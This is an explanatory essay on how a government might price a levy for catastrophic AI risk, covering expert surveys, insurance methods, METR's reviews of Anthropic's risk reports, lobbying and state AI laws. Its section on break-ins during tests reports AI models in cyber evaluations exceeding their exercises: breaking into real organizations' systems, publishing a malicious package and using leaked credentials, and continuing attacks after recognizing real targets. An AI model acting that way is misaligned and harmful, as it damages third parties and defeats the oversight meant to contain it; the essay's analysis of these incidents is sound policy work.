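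The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey made nearly the opposite objection in May 2026, arguing that worries about whether AI is insurable "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialized market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS concedes that several insurers began selling explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without federal help. But this cover is limited to about $25 million to $50 million per customer. Although they may well be right about chatbots that give bad advice, the case for a catastrophe levy concerns losses thousands of times larger.

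Some critics would rather rely on inspection. CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to check AI systems, an idea that came from Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS report. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that these organizations would have no money at stake, whereas an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay the claims.

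### No levy in force

No government appears to have enacted a levy on AI developers for catastrophic risk by December 2026. At the start of September, the American tax proposals were still bills or ideas, and none based the tax on catastrophic risk. State laws have gone further on disclosure. Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and both Illinois and New York require outside audits. Connecticut will begin licensing independent checkers through a pilot program in July 2027. As CSIS describes them, these laws put no price on the risk. China is building a national reserve for AI risks, backed by state-controlled insurers, but its purpose is to make AI insurance easier to get so that businesses adopt AI faster.

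## Setting a price for an AI catastrophe that has never happened

Suppose two analysts are advising a government on a levy to cover a trillion-dollar AI disaster. One puts the chance at 1 in 100 a year and the other at 1 in 1,000. Before expenses, the fair charge is $10 billion a year by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second. They agree to wait ten years to see who is right.

If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, the probability of ten years without one is 0.99^10, or 0.904. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability is 0.990. A quiet decade therefore favors the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.09. An official who thought the two estimates equally likely might average the two charges and set the levy at $5.5 billion. After a quiet decade, she should raise the weight on the lower estimate from 50 to 52 percent, which reduces the levy to $5.3 billion. American banks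 won rebates after a long run with few failures, but a quiet decade would justify a cut of less than 4 percent for AI developers. It would take about 250 quiet years to favor the lower estimate by ten to one.

One disaster would change the official's view far more, raising her weight on the higher estimate to 91 percent and the levy to about $9.2 billion, but only after the trillion dollars had been lost. The flood program's average of past claims was about half its long-run losses, even though it had floods to count every year.

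A safety record for AI also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Ten years of records on a river give an engineer some evidence about the next year, but the good record of weaker AI models is much less useful for judging a new one.

### Four prices from one survey

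Without a useful record, the official has to rely on judgment. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the question, reports that the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

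A levy needs a chance per year, and the question set no time limit. The official has to choose a period and spread the chance evenly over it. If she applies the result to a $1 trillion loss, she can get any of these charges:

| Answer used | Spread over 100 years | Spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 5% | 1 in 1,950 a year, $0.5 billion | 1 in 390 a year, $2.6 billion |
| Mean, 16.2% | 1 in 570 a year, $1.8 billion | 1 in 114 a year, $8.8 billion |

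The highest charge is 17 times the lowest. (Extinction would of course cost far more than $1 trillion, and a trillion-dollar disaster may be likelier than extinction, so the figures only illustrate the spread.)

An official who wants the charge to match the expected loss should use the mean of the experts' estimates rather than the median. Suppose nine experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10. If the official trusts all ten equally, the chance is their average, about 1 in 100, and the charge is $10 billion. The median leaves out the tenth expert's view and gives a charge of $100 million. But with the mean, one person sets nearly the whole price, and that person may have exaggerated for effect. Florida's hurricane fund limits this problem by giving its most pessimistic model only 5 percent of the weight.

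The time period is harder to settle. Researchers in the same survey gave a mean estimate of 14.4 percent for the next 100 years, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field. So most of the risk they see falls within that period, but their answers don't show when. Someone who thinks the danger will peak when AI first outperforms people at most work would choose 20 years. Choosing 100 years instead sounds cautious, but it cuts the levy by about 80 percent.

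The official also has to decide how large a loss to count. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion one, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion one. The expected annual loss is $1 billion plus $1 billion plus $10 billion, or $12 billion. If the levy counts only the first $1 trillion of any loss, the total falls to $2.1 billion. A ceiling makes sense for an insurance premium, because no government could pay out $100 trillion, but it makes much less sense for a charge meant to discourage recklessness, because the people harmed would still bear the loss above the ceiling.

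The formula used to estimate disaster losses can effectively cap them, even if nobody chooses a cap. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which tries to connect disaster scenarios to insurance pricing, models the frequency of disasters separately from the cost of each one. In its simplest case, costs follow an exponential curve, on which only about 1 disaster in 22,000 costs more than ten times the average. If the average were $1 trillion, a $100 trillion disaster would practically never happen. The paper offers this curve as a simple starting point, but an agency that adopted it would leave most of the tail risk out of its estimate.

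A developer can therefore seek a lower levy without disputing the survey. It can ask for the median, the longer period and a ceiling, and give a respectable reason for each. If the ceiling cut the levy in the same proportion as in the example above, granting all three requests would reduce it almost a hundredfold. People who want to stop AI development can give equally respectable reasons for the opposite choices.

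### Whom to ask

Well-known people in the field disagree even more than the survey's mean and median suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 percent from Amodei, and more than 95 percent from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many of these estimates have no time frame, and some refer to extinction while others refer to a lasting loss of control. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Journalists and activists collect such estimates because they are alarming, so a list of them probably leans high.

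Pessimism extends beyond a few famous people. In a 2023 survey cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

The choice of panel can matter as much as the choice of average. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. Still, an agency could change the levy a lot by putting more or fewer worried experts on its panel, even if it asked the same questions.

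*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate different kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, a structured way of seeking agreement. Their typical ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial". They disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, which is the estimate needed to set a levy. Estimates for cybercrime can be based on its history, but misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) has no comparable record. Better evidence may bring experts together on some questions, but they have no past frequency from which to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

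### Models and tests

Researchers largely agree on how to calculate the risk. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, the same idea as expected annual loss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks the risk into scenarios and estimates how often each one starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. It applies this method to cyberattacks that use AI.

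Such a model is much better than a vague warning because people can check it. If it predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold, and reported damage barely changes, its builders know it is wrong. This check works because companies suffer cyberattacks every day. A model of a trillion-dollar disaster could use the same equations, but there would be no losses to compare with its prediction.

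Errors also multiply when an estimate is the product of several uncertain numbers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates one AI service's yearly copyright liability at $10,000 by multiplying about 3 million queries by three small fractions and a typical award of about $32,000. If each fraction were ten times too low, the correct figure would be $10 million. The award figure comes from 202 real court awards, and the paper still warns that such models are approximate and incomplete.

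In the meantime, the agency can use tests to measure what models can do, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use the scores in setting prices. But a score measures ability, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that many steps lie between a dangerous ability and actual damage. An insurer can estimate the cost of refunds from a customer-service bot's error rate, but no one knows how much expected catastrophe losses rise with one more point on a hacking test.

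Some tests are also too easy for the newest models. In June 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR 2026). The results could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, which would have required more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

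### What METR made of Anthropic's "low"

Developers publish their own risk assessments, mostly in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and hidden, severe misalignment as "very unlikely". That month, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. If "low" means a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, the fair charge on a trillion-dollar loss is $1 billion a year. If it means 1 in 10,000, the charge is $100 million. An agency would have to ask the company which it meant, and the company would know that its answer determined how much it paid.

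In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. An assessment that would probably come out "low" in either case is weak evidence that the risk is low, just as a quiet decade is. And if the risk is low mainly because the models are not very capable, the rating becomes less reassuring as they improve.

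METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples missing from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Experts who set a levy from public documents would have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

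METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models up to mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR saw a great deal of confidential material for this work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous, even to people who had seen it.

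Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks the science is too young to support firm numbers. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. It is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to pass the tests, and hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. A levy with a rate fixed for a year would need a limit that holds for the whole year.

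### Break-ins during tests

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, but there were several near misses in 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models were doing hacking exercises that their instructions described as simulated, but someone had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

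Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In this case, the testers had deliberately left internet access on.

Insurers could estimate the expected annual loss by multiplying the number of near misses a year by the chance that one becomes a catastrophe and by the catastrophe's cost. With five near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the trillion-dollar disaster, the expected annual loss is $5 billion. If the chance is 1 in a million, it is $5 million. Records of near misses help insurers estimate how often they happen, but hardly help them estimate the chance that one becomes a catastrophe.

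Anthropic gives reasons to think the second number is small. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its released models, as is normal in these tests, and the models had been instructed to attack something. They stuck to their exercises and did not try to hide what they had done. Its newer blocking monitors would have caught this behavior reliably. However, one internal model that stopped its attack when it realized the target was real kept going in most of the reruns from earlier points. An insurer who saw only the original run would have found it reassuring.

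The count of incidents is uncertain. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million found no others as bad. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has also withdrawn its first explanation, that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks they interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue.

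Using near misses to set the price would also give developers a reason not to look for them. A company that searched 481 million transcripts and reported what it found would pay more than one that searched none. CSIS wants an incident database modeled on aviation's, which collects reports of near accidents. Leaving such reports out of the levy calculation would avoid discouraging them, but the levy would then be set without the best available data.

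### Disaster scenarios and bond prices

The American terrorism insurance program charges nothing for its guarantee, but every year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires insurers to estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The estimate for another scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, was more than $240 billion. More than 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose the same exercise for AI.

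Insurers' estimates could narrow the range of possible losses considerably. If they showed that a particular AI-assisted attack on the power grid would cost $500 billion to $1 trillion, officials could rule out figures like $50 billion or $10 trillion. But the Treasury tells insurers to assume the attack has happened, so they don't have to estimate how likely it is. If the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the price for a given loss would still vary tenfold. Insurers know most about losses they would have to pay, and they are now excluding AI from their policies, so their estimates might also leave out much of the damage.

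Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to restrain wild fears, since it gives less attention to the least plausible disasters. They also concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which would make it much harder to model than a plane crash in Virginia. Someone also has to choose the scenarios, and a developer would prefer the Treasury to study a cloud outage and leave out an engineered pandemic. Congress still has not put a price on terrorism cover after 11 of these exercises, so better damage estimates do not necessarily lead to a charge.

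Bond prices would imply a probability. If investors demanded 12 percent a year to hold a catastrophe bond, and wanted six times their expected loss, they would be putting the chance of losing their money at about 2 percent a year. If they wanted only three times, the chance would be 4 percent. This range is far narrower than the one the surveys give. But no one appears to have sold an AI catastrophe bond yet, and the event that triggered one would probably be much smaller than a trillion-dollar disaster. Carpenter and colleagues doubt that investors have the data to price one well. Investors would also have no reason to price in extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A bond could therefore help price the less severe risks, but it would provide almost no information about the worst ones.

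### Rewarding honesty when nobody learns the answer

Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people whose answers are more common than the group predicted. It can show that experts are giving their real opinions, but not that those opinions are right. Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out the next day when they are wrong about rain. Suppose an agency had surveyed experts in August 2026, when Anthropic's public explanation was that its models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Experts who honestly believed this and lowered their estimates because of it could have earned the same payments as if it had been true.

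The payments also work only if people don't already know how others will answer. Trout's ban on private polls just before the survey would not ensure this, because experts can look up the 2023 results and the government would publish its own poll. His fee scale comes from the previous survey, so anyone who knew the government's damage estimates could work out what the last group had said.

In the invented survey above, 30 percent of experts chose the highest risk when the group had predicted 15 percent, so that answer scored 0.69. If everyone has read last year's results and opinions have not changed, the group will predict 30 percent and 30 percent will choose it. The score is then the logarithm of one, which is zero, and every other answer also scores zero. Honest answers would earn nothing extra, so a developer could answer to raise its competitors' fees, or an activist to stop AI. New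 information each year would restore some of the reward, though perhaps not much.

The method also assumes that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. That is doubtful in a field with established camps, where a worried researcher may know that she is in the minority.

Trout cites a 2013 marketing study by Weaver and Prelec as evidence that the payments work, and says it agrees with the theory. Nothing suggests that anyone has tried the payments on a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe with billions of dollars at stake. An agency could run a partial test by including questions that will be answered within a year, such as whether another model will break into a real system during testing, and then giving more weight to the experts who did well. But experts who are good at judging events with a 1 in 5 chance may be no better than anyone else at telling 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

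### When uncertainty makes the price too high

Most of the errors described so far would leave the levy too low, but uncertainty can also push a price up. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability, because insurers cannot work out the largest possible loss, how often losses will happen, or what their customers are doing. An insurer in that position adds a large margin to the price or refuses to sell coverage.

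The margin can be far bigger than the expected loss. On $20 billion of cover against the 1 in 1,000 disaster, the expected loss is $20 million a year, but investors who set aside the full sum and wanted a 5 percent return would charge another $1 billion, fifty times as much. In practice, investors would spread their money over many unrelated risks and charge less, perhaps the five to seven times the expected loss that the catastrophe bond proposal assumes.

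A levy copied from such prices would overcharge developers, because a government does not need to keep the money ready. Overcharging could delay useful products and drive out smaller companies, leaving fewer and larger developers. At the extreme, a 1 in 100 annual chance of a $100 trillion disaster implies a charge of $1 trillion a year, which no AI business could pay, so the levy would amount to a ban. A ban would be correct if the estimate were right, but officials could be imposing it because of a number that nobody can check.

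A government can therefore leave out most of the private insurer's margin, but it should include its own doubt about the odds. Suppose officials are 90 percent sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, but see a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 100. The fair charge on a trillion-dollar loss is then $1.9 billion, almost twice the $1 billion they would charge on their best guess alone. The extra $900 million is part of the expected loss, though developers may call it a penalty for uncertainty.

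## 2023 to 2026: industry lobbying and the argument from competition with China

No legislature appears to have voted on a levy for catastrophic AI risk, so nobody knows how hard developers would fight one. The closest evidence is their opposition to proposed AI rules, most of which would have cost them far less than a levy of $1 billion a year.

### Lobbying in Washington

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 1,332 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists in 2025. The 2025 figure includes anyone who reported working on AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles even once, so many of these lobbyists probably had little to do with safety rules. Intuit, which makes tax software, hired 51 of them. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the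 hiring.

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*) and more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone (Oprysko 2026, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*). From July to September, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61 percent more than a year earlier (POGO 2026, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

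Companies must disclose what they lobbied about, but not which side they took, so their reported spending doesn't show how much went toward opposing regulation. Anthropic, which supports some rules on its own industry, spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, more than OpenAI, and lobbied on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)).

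### Campaign money on both sides

Much more money went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on a race if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, the largest industry network, started in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides the states. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

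A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic has given the network's nonprofit arm $40 million, on condition that the money not be spent on elections, and Amodei gave the network $1 million (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026; Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Altogether, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits by late September (Campaign Legal Center, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026).

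The groups that want stricter rules spent more on candidates than the industry's groups did. Gage, using a tracker of federal filings, puts the total at $72.3 million by November 6, with $44.4 million from the groups that want stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry's. Another tracker shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Neither figure includes state races or money that committees raised but did not spend. Meta has set up its own committees, and two of them, with $45 million and $20 million, had spent nothing when *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed them. Unspent money might still discourage a state lawmaker from sponsoring a bill, but there is no way to measure that.

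The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Manhattan district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry probably didn't gain a vote by defeating him.

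By summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Many would probably have won anyway. In the general election, the network spent most of its money on safe seats. It entered three competitive races and lost all three, including South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

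Groups that wanted stricter rules did better, but that may be because Democrats had a good year. Two of the groups together opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Most of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in that election. Public First backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. One of those Democrats was Scott Wiener, the author of California's main AI bills, who won a seat in Congress five months after Bores lost.

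Companies might still fight a levy despite these results. If a levy would cost the industry $1 billion a year, cutting the chance of a single year's levy by 3 percentage points would be worth more than the $27.9 million spent on the industry's side. Both networks say they will be active again in 2028.

### What lawmakers took out of the state bills

Wiener introduced the first of the bills, SB 1047, in February 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Early drafts also created a state agency for advanced models, funded partly by fees on developers. That August, Wiener dropped the agency and restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had happened. Anthropic, which had asked for changes of this kind, then told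 Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should make rules that affect national security. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Taken literally, that is a reason to pass a broader law. But he also emphasized how many leading AI companies were based in California. Because of the veto, OpenAI's prediction that companies would leave was never tested.

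Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dealt mostly with disclosure. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. A July 2025 draft also required independent audits from 2030, but the final bill did not. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. The RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and she negotiated changes before signing the bill in December. The final law dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and followed California's law in most of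 its text. It kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

Illinois then went further than either state with a bill, SB 315, that required an independent audit every year. Opponents argued in committee that the audits would break an understanding that three states would begin with the same framework (Capitol News Illinois). The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that his next-door neighbor could qualify as an auditor. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, said the state would be asking private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard.

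Lawmakers kept the audits but made them easier to comply with. According to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, they amended the bill at the request of Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wanted stronger rules. The amendments defined who could be an auditor, protected companies' confidential information, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Only five senators voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

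| Bill | What lawmakers weakened or removed | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | State agency for advanced models; most penalties before harm | Nothing |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Independent audits | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Ban on releasing risky models; nine-tenths of the maximum fines | Published safety plans, faster incident reports |
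| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | A year's delay to the main duties | The same, plus yearly audits and a fee |

Three of the four bills became law, but most of the provisions that could have cost a developer serious money did not. Publishing a safety plan costs little for a company that already has one. Illinois's audits are the main potentially expensive requirement that passed, and they check only whether a developer is following its own plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI told Capitol News Illinois that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something risky (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

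Illinois has also created a compulsory charge on AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's emergency agency can charge large developers for the cost of running its AI safety law. The charge does not depend on how much danger a developer creates. If the law cost $10 million a year to run and ten developers shared it equally, each would pay $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion fee for a 1 in 1,000 chance of the trillion-dollar disaster.

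The state laws already contain a legal definition of the risk and a revenue threshold that a future levy could use to decide who should pay. Illinois and California define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. New York set its threshold at 100 people. All three apply their main duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

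### Attempts to override the states

Industry groups have also lobbied Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in the competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas pushed for a version in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

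In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Pritzker signed the Illinois bill seven months later despite the administration's strong opposition. The state laws may have weakened the industry's case for a federal override. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the "patchwork" companies complained about looks more like a single standard now that three states have passed similar laws. OpenAI still preferred a federal law, but its representative told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could help set a national direction.

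A federal law overriding state AI laws could block a state levy, depending on how Congress wrote it. A law that only set safety standards might leave states free to tax developers, but a ban on any state burden specific to AI would prevent such a tax. Leading the Future was still asking for one national law when the 2026 campaign ended.

### The argument from China

A levy on American developers would take money they could spend on researchers and computing power, and their Chinese competitors would not pay it. China is instead supporting AI insurance so that its businesses adopt AI faster. If the two countries' best models are only months apart, even a small handicap might matter, especially for military uses.

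The argument also applies to safety. Moving houses off an American floodplain reduces American flood losses, but moving AI development from California to Beijing does not protect Americans from an AI catastrophe that could cross borders. Suppose American and Chinese developers each create a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of the trillion-dollar disaster, or about 1 in 1,000 together. A levy that made the American companies a fifth safer would reduce the total risk by a tenth. If it also let Chinese developers grow until their risk rose by a fifth, the total would not fall at all. If the Chinese companies were less careful to begin with, Americans could end up worse off.

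Trump used a version of this argument in November 2026. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg. Neither statement was about a levy. The first leaves room for a levy small enough not to put the United States far behind China, while the second seems to rule out any levy large enough to affect developers.

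Companies make the same argument. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, promises to strengthen national security "in the AI race against China". Leading the Future says regulation helps China and also entrenches the biggest companies. The argument may be right, but these groups would have reason to make it even if it were wrong.

### How far a levy would set a developer back

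The plausible levies are small compared with what the largest developers spend. Fortune reported in October that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026. A $1 billion levy would be about half a percent of that. The Campaign Legal Center reports that by some measures the American AI market passed $100 billion of revenue in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025. If five developers paid $1 billion each, they would pay about 5 percent of the 2026 revenue, and that share would fall quickly if revenue kept growing at the same rate.

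If a developer's useful computing power doubles every six months, a levy that left it with 1 percent less to spend on computing would keep it a little under three days behind where it would have been. With 10 percent less, it would be about four weeks behind. A country that is several months ahead could accept a delay of three days, and perhaps four weeks. Developers would also benefit if the levy made them buy safeguards that prevented a disaster, since an accident could set the whole industry back by far more than a month.

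This reply works only for a levy at the low end. If officials put the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster at 1 in 100, each developer would owe $10 billion a year, which only a few companies could pay without cutting back. Developers would also have to plan for the possibility of a new survey multiplying the levy by ten. And they might worry more about requirements attached to the levy, such as inspections or a wait for approval before each training run, because a three-month delay would cost them far more than three days of computing power.

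The American market gives the government some leverage over AI developers. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 percent of American AI sales, and developers have accepted those states' rules instead of withdrawing. A charge on sales in the United States would also apply to Chinese companies selling there, much as the Superfund taxes applied to imported oil. A charge on worldwide business would be more likely to prompt companies to threaten to move, as Britain's bank levy did.

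But a charge on American sales would be harder to connect to risk. It would miss American developers' sales abroad, and a Chinese company that released a model for anyone to download would have no American sales to charge, even if thousands of American businesses used the model. Trout's fee for each training run would follow the risk more closely, but it would fall on American developers' whole business, and foreign competitors outside the scheme would not pay it. So the design that best protects competitiveness is weaker on safety, and lawmakers who worry about China would probably choose it.

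### Public opinion and federal investigations

Voters have become much more hostile to the industry. A Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers near them. In November 2026 voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. According to Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026), Democrats ran ads about technology companies' accountability in 136 races for Congress or governor, while Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, but its bias is unlikely to explain so large a change.

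The hostility is mostly about things people can see. Opponents of local data centers cite the environment and their quality of life, and the most common theme in the Democratic ads linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more cited government corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). Voters like these might well support charging AI companies, but they might be just as happy with a tax that paid for their electricity bills as with a levy for catastrophic risk, and few would notice if that levy were a tenth of what it should be.

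Even an administration that opposes state AI laws has investigated AI companies. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, after both had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. An investigation is much easier to start than a levy, because the commission already has the power and Congress does not have to vote. An investigation also costs a company nothing in advance, unless the company changes how it works to avoid a penalty.

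### Developers that favor rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, and Anthropic has given heavily to a nonprofit that wants stricter rules. Some of this support is probably sincere. Anthropic's staff say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, and the company backed a version of SB 1047 while its largest competitors opposed it. But Anthropic asked for changes to each bill before endorsing it, and the laws it endorsed require little beyond what it was already doing.

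A large developer might also favor a levy because it would hurt smaller rivals more. A $1 billion training fee would be twice the yearly revenue of a company that earns $500 million, the smallest that the state laws treat as large, but only 1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $100 billion. The smaller company would have to give up training such models or sell itself to a bigger one. Leading the Future's warning that regulation entrenches incumbents is therefore correct for some charges, although OpenAI's president is one of the group's largest donors.

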